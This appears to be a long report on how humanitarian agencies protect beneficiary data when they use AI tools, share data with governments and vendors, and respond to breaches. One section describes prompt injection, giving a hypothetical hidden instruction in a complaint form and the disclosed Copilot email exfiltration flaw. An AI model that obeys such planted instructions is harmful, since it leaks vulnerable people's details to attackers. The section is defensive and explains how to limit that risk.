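Nobody could check directly what the worker had typed into ChatGPT, because the worker used a personal account and the department's records showed only visits to the website. Those records showed that nearly 900 employees, about 13% of the workforce, had visited the site between July and December 2023. The department later emailed them to ask how they used such tools, and ten replied.

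Senior staff also reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100. The count is rough because reviewers often couldn't tell a chatbot's writing from poor casework and sometimes disagreed about the same file. The regulator examined nine samples and concluded that staff had probably entered personal information in other cases too, though none distorted the risk to a child as badly.

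The department pointed to its technology policy, its online privacy courses and briefings for managers. The regulator found these far from sufficient because none of them included guidance for frontline staff on what they could do with ChatGPT. It ordered the department to block 15 named tools for child protection staff, regularly look for new ones, and prevent those staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. These measures had to stay in place until 5 November 2026.

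The ban was reasonable for files this dangerous, but a block on the office network doesn't stop staff from using chatbots on their personal phones. The worker had wanted to save time and write more professionally, and the block doesn't change that. An agency that bans chatbots without offering an approved tool may no longer know how its staff use them.

### What volunteers in Sudan hold back

Some aid workers set their own limits on using these tools. In *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 89 members of Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms and interviewed 15. The Rooms are a volunteer network that runs kitchens, clinics and shelters during the war, and they are named after the WhatsApp groups where they began. Of the 89 members surveyed, 49 used generative AI for this work, mostly ChatGPT and Gemini, and 43 of those 49 used it on a personal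 phone.

One interviewee, who works with women's services, stores lists of beneficiaries in an online drive but would not ask a chatbot to turn a handwritten list into a document. She also would not give a chatbot account numbers or details of payments to volunteers, because she sees AI services as "open websites" where she can't be sure that information stays secure. Her distinction is sensible because a consumer chatbot may train on what it receives, though a court can also order a storage company to hand over files.

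Another volunteer asks AI for an overview of a project and its objectives, then adds names, budgets and other details by hand. This works because an overview reads much the same whoever runs the project.

Three other interviewees described similar limits, but also ways of working that seemed to involve uploading names, numbers or original records. Ali and colleagues couldn't establish whether the volunteers had removed identifying details first. The researchers had invited participants to show their screens, and all but one declined for security and privacy reasons.

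One medical volunteer hid his phone or left it at the hospital while he worked on the front line, because "having a phone was itself a crime." He didn't have it with him when he was arrested. Armed groups could search a phone and treat a message or a search history as support for the enemy, and no retention policy at the provider would have protected him from that.

Most people who avoided AI had more ordinary reasons. Of the 30 survey respondents who didn't use it, eight didn't know how, seven distrusted the output and five had unreliable internet. In interviews, one volunteer said a colleague already handled all the data work, and another feared that invented details would damage the group's credibility with donors. About half of all respondents worried about exposing sensitive information, so many people who use these tools probably have the same concern.

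Refusing can also cause harm. One volunteer imagined a girl having a seizure in a shelter during fighting, when the trip to a doctor could kill her and a chatbot might be the only source of advice. Someone could ask about first aid for seizures without giving the girl's name or location. Shared accounts are a bigger problem in practice. Some volunteers share logins because they can't afford their own, and everyone with the password may be able to see what the others have entered.

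The survey was not representative, and it probably missed the volunteers with the worst access. The researchers themselves used GPT-6 through a ChatGPT Pro account to help translate and analyse the interviews. They first told participants, generalised places and roles, and turned off training on the chats.

### Assistants that can search the files

A caseworker who pastes one note into a chatbot can expose at most that note, but an assistant connected to the agency's file store can reach far more. When someone asks it a question, the software searches the store for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer.

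Many organisations give staff access to more files than they need. This does limited harm when people have to know where to look, but an assistant searches everything the account can open. A temporary clerk who asks "Which families have left Block C, and where did they go?" could receive a family's new address from a folder the clerk didn't know existed. The problem is worse if the assistant uses a single master account for everyone, because it can answer any employee's question from any file.

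Outsiders can exploit the same access through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a model will process. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Suppose Sami, the brother-in-law who hits Amina, gets a friend to send the agency a complaint form. The form includes a line in tiny white letters instructing any AI system to find Amina Daro's address and include it in the reply. A person wouldn't see the line, but the software would pass it to the model with the rest of the form.

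In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that made this kind of attack possible. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, Copilot could gather internal data and place it in a web address. The employee's software loaded that address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no customers who had been harmed.

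The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that an attacker can steal data through an AI assistant only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text from strangers, and has some way to send information out. Aid agencies can't easily avoid text from strangers, because they ask for it through complaint forms, messages and referrals from partners. They can more easily restrict the other two. An assistant that summarises complaints doesn't need the case files, and one that searches case files doesn't need to load web pages or send email.

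If an assistant can also take actions, an instruction hidden in a document could make it change the delivery point for a ration or cancel a card. Requiring a person to approve each action helps if the screen shows exactly what will happen and staff don't have to approve so many actions that they stop checking. Telling the model to ignore instructions in documents also helps somewhat, but the system still needs limits that the model can't override.

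### Giving the assistant less

Amina's caseworker could have written the letter without sending any case data. She could have asked for a formal letter requesting a transfer on safety grounds, with gaps for the details, and filled them in herself, as the volunteer in Sudan does with names and budgets. The model didn't need details about Amina, Sami or the checkpoint to draft it. Staff can use templates like this for referrals, appointment letters and funding reports.

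A chatbot can't summarise a long file without its text, but a program on the agency's own computer can pseudonymise the text before sending it, then put the real names back into the answer. The Victorian case is a good argument for doing this automatically instead of relying on tired staff. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes an open-weight model made for this purpose, which an agency can adapt to its own data. The details of Amina's story may still identify her, as they did in her masked note, so the most dangerous files shouldn't go to a hosted service even after redaction.

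Per-case access limits what an assistant can find. When a caseworker opens file H-2087, the software checks that she is assigned to it and lets the assistant search only that file. The check happens outside the model, so hidden instructions can't bypass it. An instruction planted in the file can leak at most that file. The drawback is that the caseworker can't ask the assistant whether a man who threatened one woman has also threatened others. An agency could give that search to one or two senior staff, through a separate tool that can't send anything out.

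The agency, like the provider, has to keep conversations for only a short time. Many assistants save them in the agency's own database, which can become a second set of case files that nobody remembers to protect. Deleting these conversations after a few days removes most of the danger, but it also leaves investigators without evidence of misuse, as in Victoria. A useful compromise is to delete the text quickly and keep a record of who used the assistant on which case and when.

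### Signpost AI

Signpost AI, which the International Rescue Committee leads, avoids much of this risk because of the task it was designed to do. The wider Signpost programme answers displaced people's questions about asylum, clinics and other services through websites and messaging apps. In pilots that began in 2024, the assistant drafted replies for the programme's human moderators. It searched Signpost's published articles, passed the relevant ones to a language model with the person's question, and returned a draft that the moderator could correct or discard.

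An assistant built this way needs no case files. Its library is public, so a hidden instruction in someone's message can't make it retrieve private records. A moderator may notice if the draft looks strange, and can also catch a wrong clinic address before someone travels there. This review takes staff time, but an agency that lets the assistant reply directly to save that time loses both checks.

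The question can still be dangerous. If Amina writes, "My husband's brother hits me, I live in Block C, where can I go?", she has disclosed the abuse and where she lives to the messaging company, the agency and possibly a model provider. The service should remove names and locations the search doesn't need, but keep enough to recommend a nearby shelter. It should also tell people early in the conversation what not to write. Sami may look at Amina's phone, so she needs an easy way to erase the exchange from it, and the agency shouldn't send her follow-up messages unless she says it is safe.

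### What a local model gives up

An agency can avoid sending text to a provider by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Critics usually object that these models are less accurate. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, published in June 2026, tested this on the common task of deciding what an interviewee in a camp most needs. KoboToolbox ran the study and offers AI coding in its software, so it has an interest in the result.

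The researchers used 150 invented interviews in English. Two experienced people sorted them into nine categories, such as food, physical safety and discrimination, and a third settled their disagreements. Each of 46 model configurations then coded every interview seven times, and the most frequent answer counted. The study measured agreement with the human answers by Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

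A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Thirty-two of the 46 reached 0.80, the usual standard for reliable coding. The table compares the best hosted model with four open-weight ones. "Unrelated need" means the model chose a need that did not come up in the interview.

| Model | Type | Main need correct | Unrelated need | Recognising discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
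| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hosted | 92.6% | 0.9% | Strong |
| Gemma 4 26B | Open-weight | 89.3% | 1.3% | Strong |
| GPT-oss-120b | Open-weight | 88.3% | 0.6% | Weak |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | 87.8% | 1.2% | Strong |
| GPT-oss-20b | Open-weight | 83.2% | 1.6% | Weak |

An agency that chose GPT-oss-120b over Gemini would get the main need wrong in about 43 more of every 1,000 interviews. In most of its errors, GPT-oss-120b picked another need the person had also described as important. The study therefore gives partial credit for such answers, which narrows the gap to 2.9 percentage points (93.0% for GPT-oss-120b and 95.9% for Gemini).

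A model's weakness on discrimination matters more than its average performance. If a clinic turns Tavi speakers away, a weak model tends to record this as a need for medical treatment, and the agency may send medicine to the clinic that refuses them. The researchers tested this with 19 interviews, calling a model "weak" if it got at least four wrong and "strong" if it missed at most one. Both larger Gemma models were strong, so an agency can keep its data in-house without accepting this flaw. Of the 14 models the researchers examined closely, 13 had difficulty with physical safety, including hosted ones, so people should check those interviews whichever model the agency uses.

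The choice among open-weight models matters more than the choice between open and hosted. Mistral Large 3, also open-weight, assigned an unrelated need 44.7% of the time. Gemma 4 31B scored an alpha of 0.868 with reasoning turned on and 0.733 with it off, so an agency that turns reasoning off to get faster answers loses much of the benefit. The tests date from April 2026, and newer open-weight and hosted models have appeared since. Real interviews in Arabic or Pashto, with interruptions and poor translation, would probably be harder for all of them.

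Running a model locally also takes equipment and skill. OpenAI designed GPT-oss-120b to fit on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, an expensive part made for data centres, while GPT-oss-20b can run on a good laptop. Most field offices could afford only the smaller model, which had the lowest accuracy in the table. An agency could run the larger model for all its offices on one server at headquarters, but it would need a reliable connection and someone to maintain the server. Renting a server costs less at first but puts the text on another company's computer, and that company may have to comply with a court order for it.

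Local hosting protects the text from the provider but not from someone who takes the machine. If an office in Sarel camp kept the model, the files and the chat history on one laptop, a militia that raided the office could get all of them. Where a raid is more likely than a court order, a hosted service with zero retention may be safer, as long as the files aren't on the laptop either.

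## Sharing data with donors, governments and technology companies

An agency that runs every AI tool on its own machines still shares data with others. Donors want proof that aid arrived, host governments want to know who lives in the camps, and other agencies want to avoid interviewing the same families twice. Once the agency shares a copy, its access rules and deletion dates apply to that copy only if the recipient agrees to follow them.

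Data protection law separates controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, who handle it on a controller's instructions. A ministry that receives a refugee list becomes a controller in its own right. A company that hosts the same list is normally a processor, so the agency keeps legal control of the data.

| Route | Who controls the copy afterwards | What the agency can still do |
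|---|---|---|
| Report to a donor | The donor, and any auditor it appoints | Object to new uses, if the grant agreement limits them |
| Joint registration with a government | The government controls its copy, the agency its own | Protest, or withhold later updates |
| Contracted vendor | The agency in law, the vendor largely in practice | Give instructions, inspect, demand deletion, end the contract |
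| Research partner | Usually the university, within the agreement it signed | Enforce the agreement, refuse further data |
| Legal compulsion | The authority that demanded the data | Contest the demand beforehand, but do very little afterwards |

These routes for sharing data overlap, because a donor government may also run an immigration police force, and a court may order a vendor to hand over data. A trained model that still holds individual records is also a copy of the data.

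### Rohingya refugees and the lists sent to Myanmar

In January 2018 UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh agreed to share data on the Rohingya, a persecuted minority who had fled Myanmar. From June they jointly registered the refugees, taking fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of each family and its home village. Bangladesh then issued "Smart Cards", which refugees needed to get food, health care and other services.

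Bangladesh also used the data to prepare lists for Myanmar to use in deciding whom to accept back. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Bangladesh submitted at least 830,000 names between 2018 and 2021, with biometric and other data for each person. Myanmar reportedly agreed to take about 42,000. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had no part in drawing up the lists, but that those from 2019 onwards contained data from the joint registration, including non-digital thumbprints.

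UNHCR and Human Rights Watch disagree about whether the refugees consented to having their data shared with Myanmar. UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) describes separate questions about sharing data with partners that provide aid and with Myanmar. UNHCR says staff explained that refusing would not affect anyone's aid and confirmed each family's answer at least twice. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said they believed registration was only for the card, services and a headcount. The other remembered the question about Myanmar but thought he would lose the card if he refused. One man found a box on his receipt already ticked "yes", though nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

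Twenty-one of the 24 later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and they hid in other camps because they feared Bangladesh would send them back. As of June 2021, Bangladesh had not forced any of the refugees in the camps to return.

This sample was not representative, since Myanmar had cleared only about 5% of the people on the lists. But staff asked their questions long before Myanmar chose whom to clear, so these refugees probably had much the same experience at registration as everyone else. The number of families who refused would help settle the matter, but UNHCR officials told Human Rights Watch only that the vast majority had agreed.

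The size of the lists also makes it hard to believe that refugees freely chose to be on them. UNHCR put the number of Rohingya in Bangladesh at about 880,000, so the names sent to Myanmar would cover roughly 94% of them. This comparison is imprecise because the first lists didn't draw on the joint registration. Still, either nearly everyone willingly gave their details to the government they had fled, or consent did little to limit what Bangladesh sent.

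UNHCR had a serious reason to record where people came from. Most Rohingya have no papers to prove that they lived in Myanmar, and without proof they may never be able to return. The weakness was that families who needed the card to get food had to answer the question about Myanmar during the same visit. UNHCR's own handbook warns against linking registration to repatriation for this reason, though the agency argues that the rule covers signing people up to return, not checking who is eligible. UNHCR staff also told Human Rights Watch that they had carried out several risk assessments but no "full-fledged" impact assessment.

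UNHCR could have recorded former residence at a separate appointment, kept the record itself, and given each family a signed copy to use if they ever chose to go home. Bangladesh might have rejected that arrangement, since it had promised to give Myanmar lists of refugees. But once UNHCR had handed over the data, it had no technical means of stopping Bangladesh from sending those lists.

### The World Food Programme and Palantir

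Palantir is a US data analytics company that works for the US military, intelligence agencies and immigration enforcement. WFP began a pilot with the company in 2017 and in 2019 announced a five-year partnership worth about $45 million. In the announcement, WFP said that even small savings would add up because it assisted some 90 million people. The pilot alone had saved $30 million, according to WFP figures quoted in Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics*. WFP's logistics system, DOTS, now runs on Palantir's Foundry software.

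WFP said in 2019 that it would keep full control of its data and share no personally identifiable information under its agreement with Palantir. Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re: Palantir Agreement* (2019) called the second assurance "largely invalid". It also objected to a plan to use algorithms to flag "potential misuse", because nobody could know what biases Palantir's models had picked up from the company's work for other clients.

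Sources disagree about whether data on WFP recipients reaches Palantir's software. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from campaigners, quotes a WFP director who told a UN committee that "there's no beneficiary information transiting through that software". WFP management repeated this in a letter to staff. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* states that the system includes beneficiary data in aggregate form. Both statements can be true if WFP uses "beneficiary information" to mean only records about individuals.

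The Forum also cites research by the campaign group Tech for Bad, which found that WFP's reporting lists DOTS as an application used with SCOPE, the agency's beneficiary register, for "data reconciliation". That could mean comparing the total rations sent to a site with the total handed out, or matching individual claims. Outsiders can't tell which, because WFP has not published the contract or a description of what data passes between the two systems.

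Totals can be dangerous too, because figures for how much food goes to each site, and by which road, show where people are gathering and how an army could cut them off. The Forum accepts there is no proof that anyone has misused WFP's data this way.

In August 2025 WFP's internal auditors rated the privacy and risk management failures in its partnership with Palantir "high priority" and found no "clearly defined exit strategy". The audit became public through a leak, which the campaign petition *Tell the UN World Food Programme* credits to France 24 and the news site PassBlue. The Forum says a 2020 legal audit reportedly flagged wording that let Palantir "utilise data for performance improvement". WFP still renewed the contract for five years. The Forum dates the renewal to July 2026, but *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) described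 it as still in preparation on 10 August.

The missing exit strategy is probably the most serious of these findings. A customer enforces a contract mainly by threatening to leave, and that threat isn't credible if leaving would stop its logistics. Any replacement would also add a large bill while aid budgets are falling, because Palantir provided most of the service free and WFP paid it only about $2.5 million for related support between 2017 and 2024.

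Organisations that never chose Palantir may also be affected. Privacy International reports a warning from Tech for Bad that data from WFP's partners could end up in Foundry without their informed consent. A small charity that distributes WFP's food should therefore ask where its reports will go before it signs an agreement, and send totals instead of individual records where it can.

### Crisis Text Line and its spin-off

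Crisis Text Line, a US charity, counsels people in distress, many of them suicidal, by text message. In 2018 it launched a company, Loris, which sells software that helps customer service staff handle difficult conversations. Loris built the software partly on the charity's conversations, after Crisis Text Line had removed names and other identifying details. The charity owned part of the company, and the two shared a chief executive for a time. Loris had also promised the charity some of its revenue, which might have helped pay for more counselling.

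Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022. Crisis Text Line first replied that the data was fully anonymised and that texters had consented, meaning they had accepted terms of service about 50 paragraphs long. Three days later it ended the agreement and asked Loris to delete the data. Board member danah boyd wrote that sharing the conversations had been wrong, and that the charity had shared none since its leadership changed in 2020.

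The main objection was to what Loris used the conversations for. People who text a helpline about wanting to die expect a counsellor to read their messages, and could hardly expect a company to use them to learn how to calm angry customers. Nobody showed that Loris or anyone else had identified a texter, and better anonymisation would not have answered the main objection. It might also have been unreliable, because AI agents can now often trace the speakers in redacted interviews. Deleting the conversations would not by itself have removed what Loris's models had learned from them.

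### When a government demands the records

In March 2025 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wrote to charities and local governments that had received federal grants to shelter migrants. It gave them 30 days to supply the names and contact details of the migrants they had helped and list the services provided. It suggested that recipients might have broken a law against people smuggling and asked their executives to swear that they knew of no violations.

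Federal officials had processed these migrants at the border before releasing them, so the government already knew who most of them were. The charities' files could add where the migrants were living and how to reach them. Because the demand came from their funder, the charities risked losing money as well as facing legal action if they refused. A shelter can resist more easily when it negotiates the grant, by asking to be paid per occupied bed based on a headcount instead of a list of names.

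Courts don't always protect a charity that refuses to give the government its records. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas demanded records from Annunciation House, a Catholic charity that shelters migrants in El Paso, and the charity sued to stop him. It won at first, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled in May 2025 that he could pursue his case against the charity.

Under rules introduced in March 2025, Israel requires international aid organisations working in Gaza and the West Bank to hand over details of their Palestinian staff, including names and identity numbers, but not details of the people they help. Israel says it needs the staff details to detect links to armed groups. Many organisations refused, fearing for their staff in a war that had already killed hundreds of aid workers. Médecins Sans Frontières offered a partial list in January 2026, then withdrew the offer because it had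 no assurance that its staff would be safe. Personnel files need their own protection, partly because interrogators can ask a caseworker about her clients.

A government can also demand data from the company that stores it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider under US jurisdiction that receives a valid order must hand over data it controls, even if the server is outside the United States. A court can forbid the provider from telling its customer about the order. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent, though he said this had not happened.

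An American company may still have to hand data over to US authorities even if the agency chooses to store it in the company's European data centre. A provider with no US presence may avoid US orders, but it has to obey its own government. If the agency encrypts its files and keeps the only key, the provider can't hand over readable data to any government. This works for storage and backups, but not for an AI assistant on the provider's servers, which has to process unencrypted text.

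UN agencies have an additional defence in the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which makes the UN's archives and documents inviolable wherever they are. This should cover files on a company's server. In practice, the company has to raise the immunity itself or warn the UN in time for its lawyers to do so, and a secrecy order could prevent the warning. The immunity doesn't cover a copy that belongs to someone else, such as the one Bangladesh held, or the files of a local charity that works alongside a UN agency.

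Some authorities ignore it. In August 2024, Houthi authorities in Yemen entered the UN human rights office in Sanaa and took documents and vehicles.

### Coded data in someone else's hands

Agencies often replace names with codes before they share a table, and tell the people in it, or themselves, that they have shared no personal data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice examined this claim in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

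The court held that a comment expressing someone's opinion is information about that person. It also held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who has it. If Deloitte had no means reasonably likely to identify the writers, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the duty to tell people where their data will be sent depends on the sender's position when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the writers, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, even if Deloitte could not identify them. The court sent the case back to a lower court to decide the remaining points.

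Suppose an agency sends a university abroad a pseudonymised table that includes Amina Daro's record. The university has no key, no lists from Sarel camp and no realistic way to get them. The table may not be personal data for the university's researchers, but it still is for the agency, which has the key. If the agency is under EU law, it needs a legal ground to share the table, and it has to tell Amina about the recipient when it collects her answers. The ruling is of little help if the university is likely to pass the table on to someone who can identify her.

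In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this test into the GDPR. Under the proposal, information would not become personal data for its holder merely because a later recipient might be able to identify people. That would help the university in the example but leave Amina less protected, since the danger to her comes mainly from later recipients. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition in February 2026, arguing that it went beyond the ruling and would narrow the protection of personal data. The proposal can take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states agree, so charities would be unwise to base their designs on it.

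### Protocols, totals and visits

An information sharing protocol sets the rules before anyone asks for data. In Sarel camp, it might let anyone publish the number of households in each block, let agencies share household lists only if the two have signed an agreement, and bar survivors' files from leaving the organisation except in a referral. It probably helps junior staff most, because they can point to it when an official or a colleague asks for the full list. No court enforces it, and it doesn't bind a government that never signed. The other agencies can stop sharing with a member that breaks it, but they may hesitate if that member runs the food distribution.

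Totals protect people more reliably, because the recipient can't leak or misuse rows it never had. Most donors need little else. A donor that wants to check for invented families can send an auditor to the agency's office to inspect files picked at random. If 5% of the families were invented, the chance that 60 random files would all be genuine is

0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%

An auditor who checks 60 of 1,200 household files at random and finds no fakes can be about 95% sure that fewer than one family in 20 is invented. The auditor can take away a single page of results, and the donor never receives the other 1,140 households' details. This gives weaker assurance than a full list would, and a dishonest office could prepare convincing files. Totals for small groups still need care because they can reveal information about individuals.

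When researchers need individual records, the agency can run their analysis on its own server instead of sending them a copy of the data. On OpenSAFELY, a platform for English health records, researchers write and test their code on dummy data, the platform runs it on the real records, and trained staff check the resulting tables before releasing them. The agency keeps a log of every query and can stop the work at any time, which no agreement can guarantee once a university has its own copy. The method needs a secure server, an engineer and someone who can recognise when a table might identify people. It also rules out open-ended exploration of the records, which is often how analysts notice errors.

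### Software that changes after purchase

A technology vendor needs more than aggregate totals, so the agency has to rely on its contract to protect the data. EU law requires data processors to follow the customer's instructions, get permission before using subcontractors, and delete or return the data when the service ends. Older contracts often don't cover the problems that AI adds.

| Subject | What the contract should require | Where it can fail |
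|---|---|---|
| Training | No use of the data to train or improve any product, even after the vendor removes names | The agency can't see what the vendor trains on |
| New AI features | Off until the agency turns them on | Vendors of free and cheap plans rarely negotiate |
| Subcontractors | A current list, advance notice and a right to object | Objecting may only allow the agency to cancel |
| Change of ownership | Notice, and a right to leave and have the data deleted first | A bankruptcy may move faster, or a court may decide |
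| Government demands | Prompt notice, and a duty to challenge weak demands | A secrecy order can forbid the notice |
| Exit | Export in a usable format, then deletion by a fixed date | Copies may survive in backups |

Vague wording can defeat the first of these terms. "Performance improvement", the phrase reported from WFP's contract, could mean making one customer's searches faster or training a product for every customer. Subcontractors matter because the model behind an AI feature often belongs to another company, and each extra company gives attackers another way to reach the data.

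Contracts only help if someone reviews the tool. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a study for the digital rights group Access Now based on 70 interviews, found that AI mostly reaches aid organisations through updates and add-ons to software they already have. A purchase goes through legal and technical checks, but an update may bring only a notification or revised terms, which somebody accepts with a click.

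Coppi's example is Tessa, a chatbot that began as Karim, a prototype meant for displaced young people in Lebanon. The US National Eating Disorders Association later adopted it under the new name. Tessa could give only answers written in advance until Cass, the company behind it, added generative AI in an upgrade. Tessa then gave users potentially harmful answers and was eventually withdrawn. The association said nobody had told it about the change, while Cass said the contract allowed it. A similar upgrade could also start sending users' messages to a new model provider without the charity noticing.

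None of the organisations that Coppi consulted had an official procurement protocol for such systems. Staff often search a product's specifications for keywords, and they scrutinise requests from protection teams more closely than those from administrative offices. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it gives too little scrutiny to assistants built into email or spreadsheets, which arrive through the administrative office and which caseworkers then use on the most sensitive files. Several experts described due diligence as a box-checking exercise in which each party trusts the other to have done the real assessment.

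An agency could close part of the gap by assigning one person to read update notices and repeating the impact assessment whenever a vendor adds AI to software that handles beneficiary data. Small charities will struggle to do even this. Since dozens of them use the same few office suites, they could share one assessment of a common product or ask a donor to pay for it.

A change of ownership can make a vendor's promises about data less reliable. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among the assets for sale, and a non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought it. A vendor's change of direction can matter just as much, even without a sale. Coppi notes that OpenAI announced a partnership with the International Rescue Committee in 2024 and agreed to supply AI to the US military less than two years later. A contract clause about ownership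 would not cover that kind of change, so an agency that needs armed groups to see it as neutral might also want the right to leave if its vendor starts working for one side of a war.

Coppi thinks the best way to reduce these risks is for organisations to develop their own software, on open-source systems and with trusted providers, but concedes that most won't be able to afford this soon. The UN's computing centre now offers UN agencies AI hosting and a closed environment for testing. Most local charities have no equivalent and depend on free licences, whose terms they can't negotiate.

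### What it costs to keep data back

Refusing to share data also harms people. If three agencies in Sarel camp each need to know who has lost a breadwinner, and none will share its survey, Amina has to describe her husband's detention to three strangers. Each interview takes her time, creates another record of the checkpoint, and may distress her. One well-protected record that the other two agencies can query would expose her less than three records.

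Some people may also get nothing. Suppose one agency feeds 700 of the camp's 1,200 households and another feeds 650. Together they report 1,350, so the camp appears to be fully covered. But if 200 households are on both lists, the two agencies reach only

700 + 650 − 200 = 1,150

and 50 households get no food. Totals alone can't reveal this. The agencies could exchange their lists, which is dangerous, or use a protocol such as xDup to find the overlap without doing so. That would show that 50 households are missing but not which ones, so staff would still have to walk through the camp and ask.

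Referrals are the hardest case, because the details that make a file dangerous are often the ones the next organisation needs. If Amina decides to leave, the shelter has to know that Sami is violent and that the block leader would tell him where she went. Under a policy that forbids sharing survivors' files, Amina would have to explain this again on arrival, or the shelter might phone the block leader without knowing the risk. The caseworker can instead ask Amina what she wants the shelter to know and send only that to one named person, leaving out the pharmacy and the checkpoint.

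## Data breaches and limiting their damage

A caseworker making a referral can choose what the shelter learns about Amina Daro, but an intruder usually takes everything within reach. No agency can be sure of keeping intruders out for as long as it keeps a register, so it also has to decide in advance how much data a single break-in can expose.

### The World Food Programme in Gaza

WFP's self-registration application lets people in Gaza apply online for food and cash. More than 2 million people, nearly the whole population, have entered their details. The application was attacked on 14 May 2026. WFP told the people affected 17 days later, on 31 May, through the messaging app Telegram, and the attack became public in June.

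Goldberg and Loy's *Data of 600,000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber-attack* (The New Humanitarian, 2026) reports both what WFP confirmed and what an anonymous whistleblower said. WFP confirmed the date of the attack and that it exposed names, ID numbers, mobile numbers and locations from about 600,000 households. Antoniuk's *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* adds that the locations included neighbourhoods. WFP said it had shut down the platform and that the intruder had not reached SCOPE, its main beneficiary register.

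The whistleblower said an outside expert warned WFP about weaknesses in the application two days before the attack. According to this account, the Palestine office passed the warning to headquarters in Rome, where the security team said it had fixed the problem. The intruder got in that same day, and WFP noticed a day or two later. The whistleblower also said that WFP had not assessed the risk to people in Gaza by 31 May. WFP said it couldn't answer questions about the timeline beyond the date of the attack. *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), a statement by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, attributes the warning to WFP's own staff. Both accounts may describe the same warning, since staff forwarded it. If the whistleblower is right, WFP had enough warning but didn't check that the fix worked.

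As of June, WFP had not said who the intruder was or how they got in, and no findings from its investigation appear to have become public since. It said it knew of no misuse of the data.

The number of people affected is also unclear. Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups and researchers, notes that each application includes the names and ID numbers of family members. Just over 2 million people are registered, so 600,000 households could include most or all of them. The application also asks about pregnancies, disabilities, marital status, how often a family has fled since October 2023 and when it last moved. WFP did not list these answers among the exposed data.

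The danger depends on who has the data. Israel already controls the Palestinian population registry, so its forces would learn little from names and ID numbers alone, but they could learn much more from a displaced family's current neighbourhood and phone number. A scammer, however, could use the names and numbers to pose as WFP. A 2022 audit had found that nobody had assessed or reduced the risks of collecting personal data in WFP's Palestine operations, because the office lacked the technical capacity.

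### The ICRC's tracing records

The ICRC (2022) has published a much fuller account of the attack on Restoring Family Links, the programme through which the Red Cross and Red Crescent search for missing people and reconnect families. The servers held names, locations and contact details for more than 515,000 people, including detainees. The records came from at least 60 national societies.

The intruders entered the ICRC's systems on 9 November 2021 through a flaw in login software. Computer Weekly identifies the product as Zoho's ADSelfService Plus, which lets employees reset their own passwords. Zoho had released a fix about two months earlier, but the ICRC, which installs tens of thousands of fixes a year, had not yet applied it. Once inside, the intruders used tools that let them pass as legitimate users or administrators. The data was encrypted, but a working system has to decrypt records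 for its users, so intruders posing as users could read them too.

Antivirus software blocked some of the attackers' files, but they had designed most of the files to avoid detection. Their code contained the hardware address of the servers they were targeting. The ICRC discovered the attackers only after installing more advanced monitoring software, and on 18 January 2022, 70 days after the break-in, it established that they had been able to read the data. The ICRC presumes they also copied it. Nobody asked for a ransom, and the ICRC knew of no publication or sale of the data.

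The ICRC took the compromised servers offline, which shut down the systems that normally helped reunite 12 people a day with their families. By mid-February, staff could offer basic tracing by other means, but British Red Cross' *Statement on International Committee of the Red Cross cyber attack* (2022) shows that the service was still offline on 25 February. By then, the shutdown had been public for 37 days. At the usual rate, about 440 people would have been reunited with their families in that time, though the workarounds may have made some of those reunions possible. The systems were running again by June, with two-factor login and better monitoring. Restoring them was much easier because the intruders had deleted nothing.

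The corrected version of the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022) explains that the attack targeted the ICRC's own servers, not the company that hosted them. Some accounts blame a supplier because the ICRC at first did so itself. The French Red Cross's notice to affected people, *Cyber security incident and data breach affecting data hosted by ICRC servers*, still places the breach at a data centre provider. An agency that believed the earlier account might change its hosting company and leave its own software unpatched.

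### Blackbaud and its 13,000 customers

The 2020 Blackbaud breach happened at a supplier, a US company that sells fundraising and administrative software to charities, schools and hospitals. *Blackbaud Complaint* sets out the allegations made by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection regulator, and Blackbaud later settled the case.

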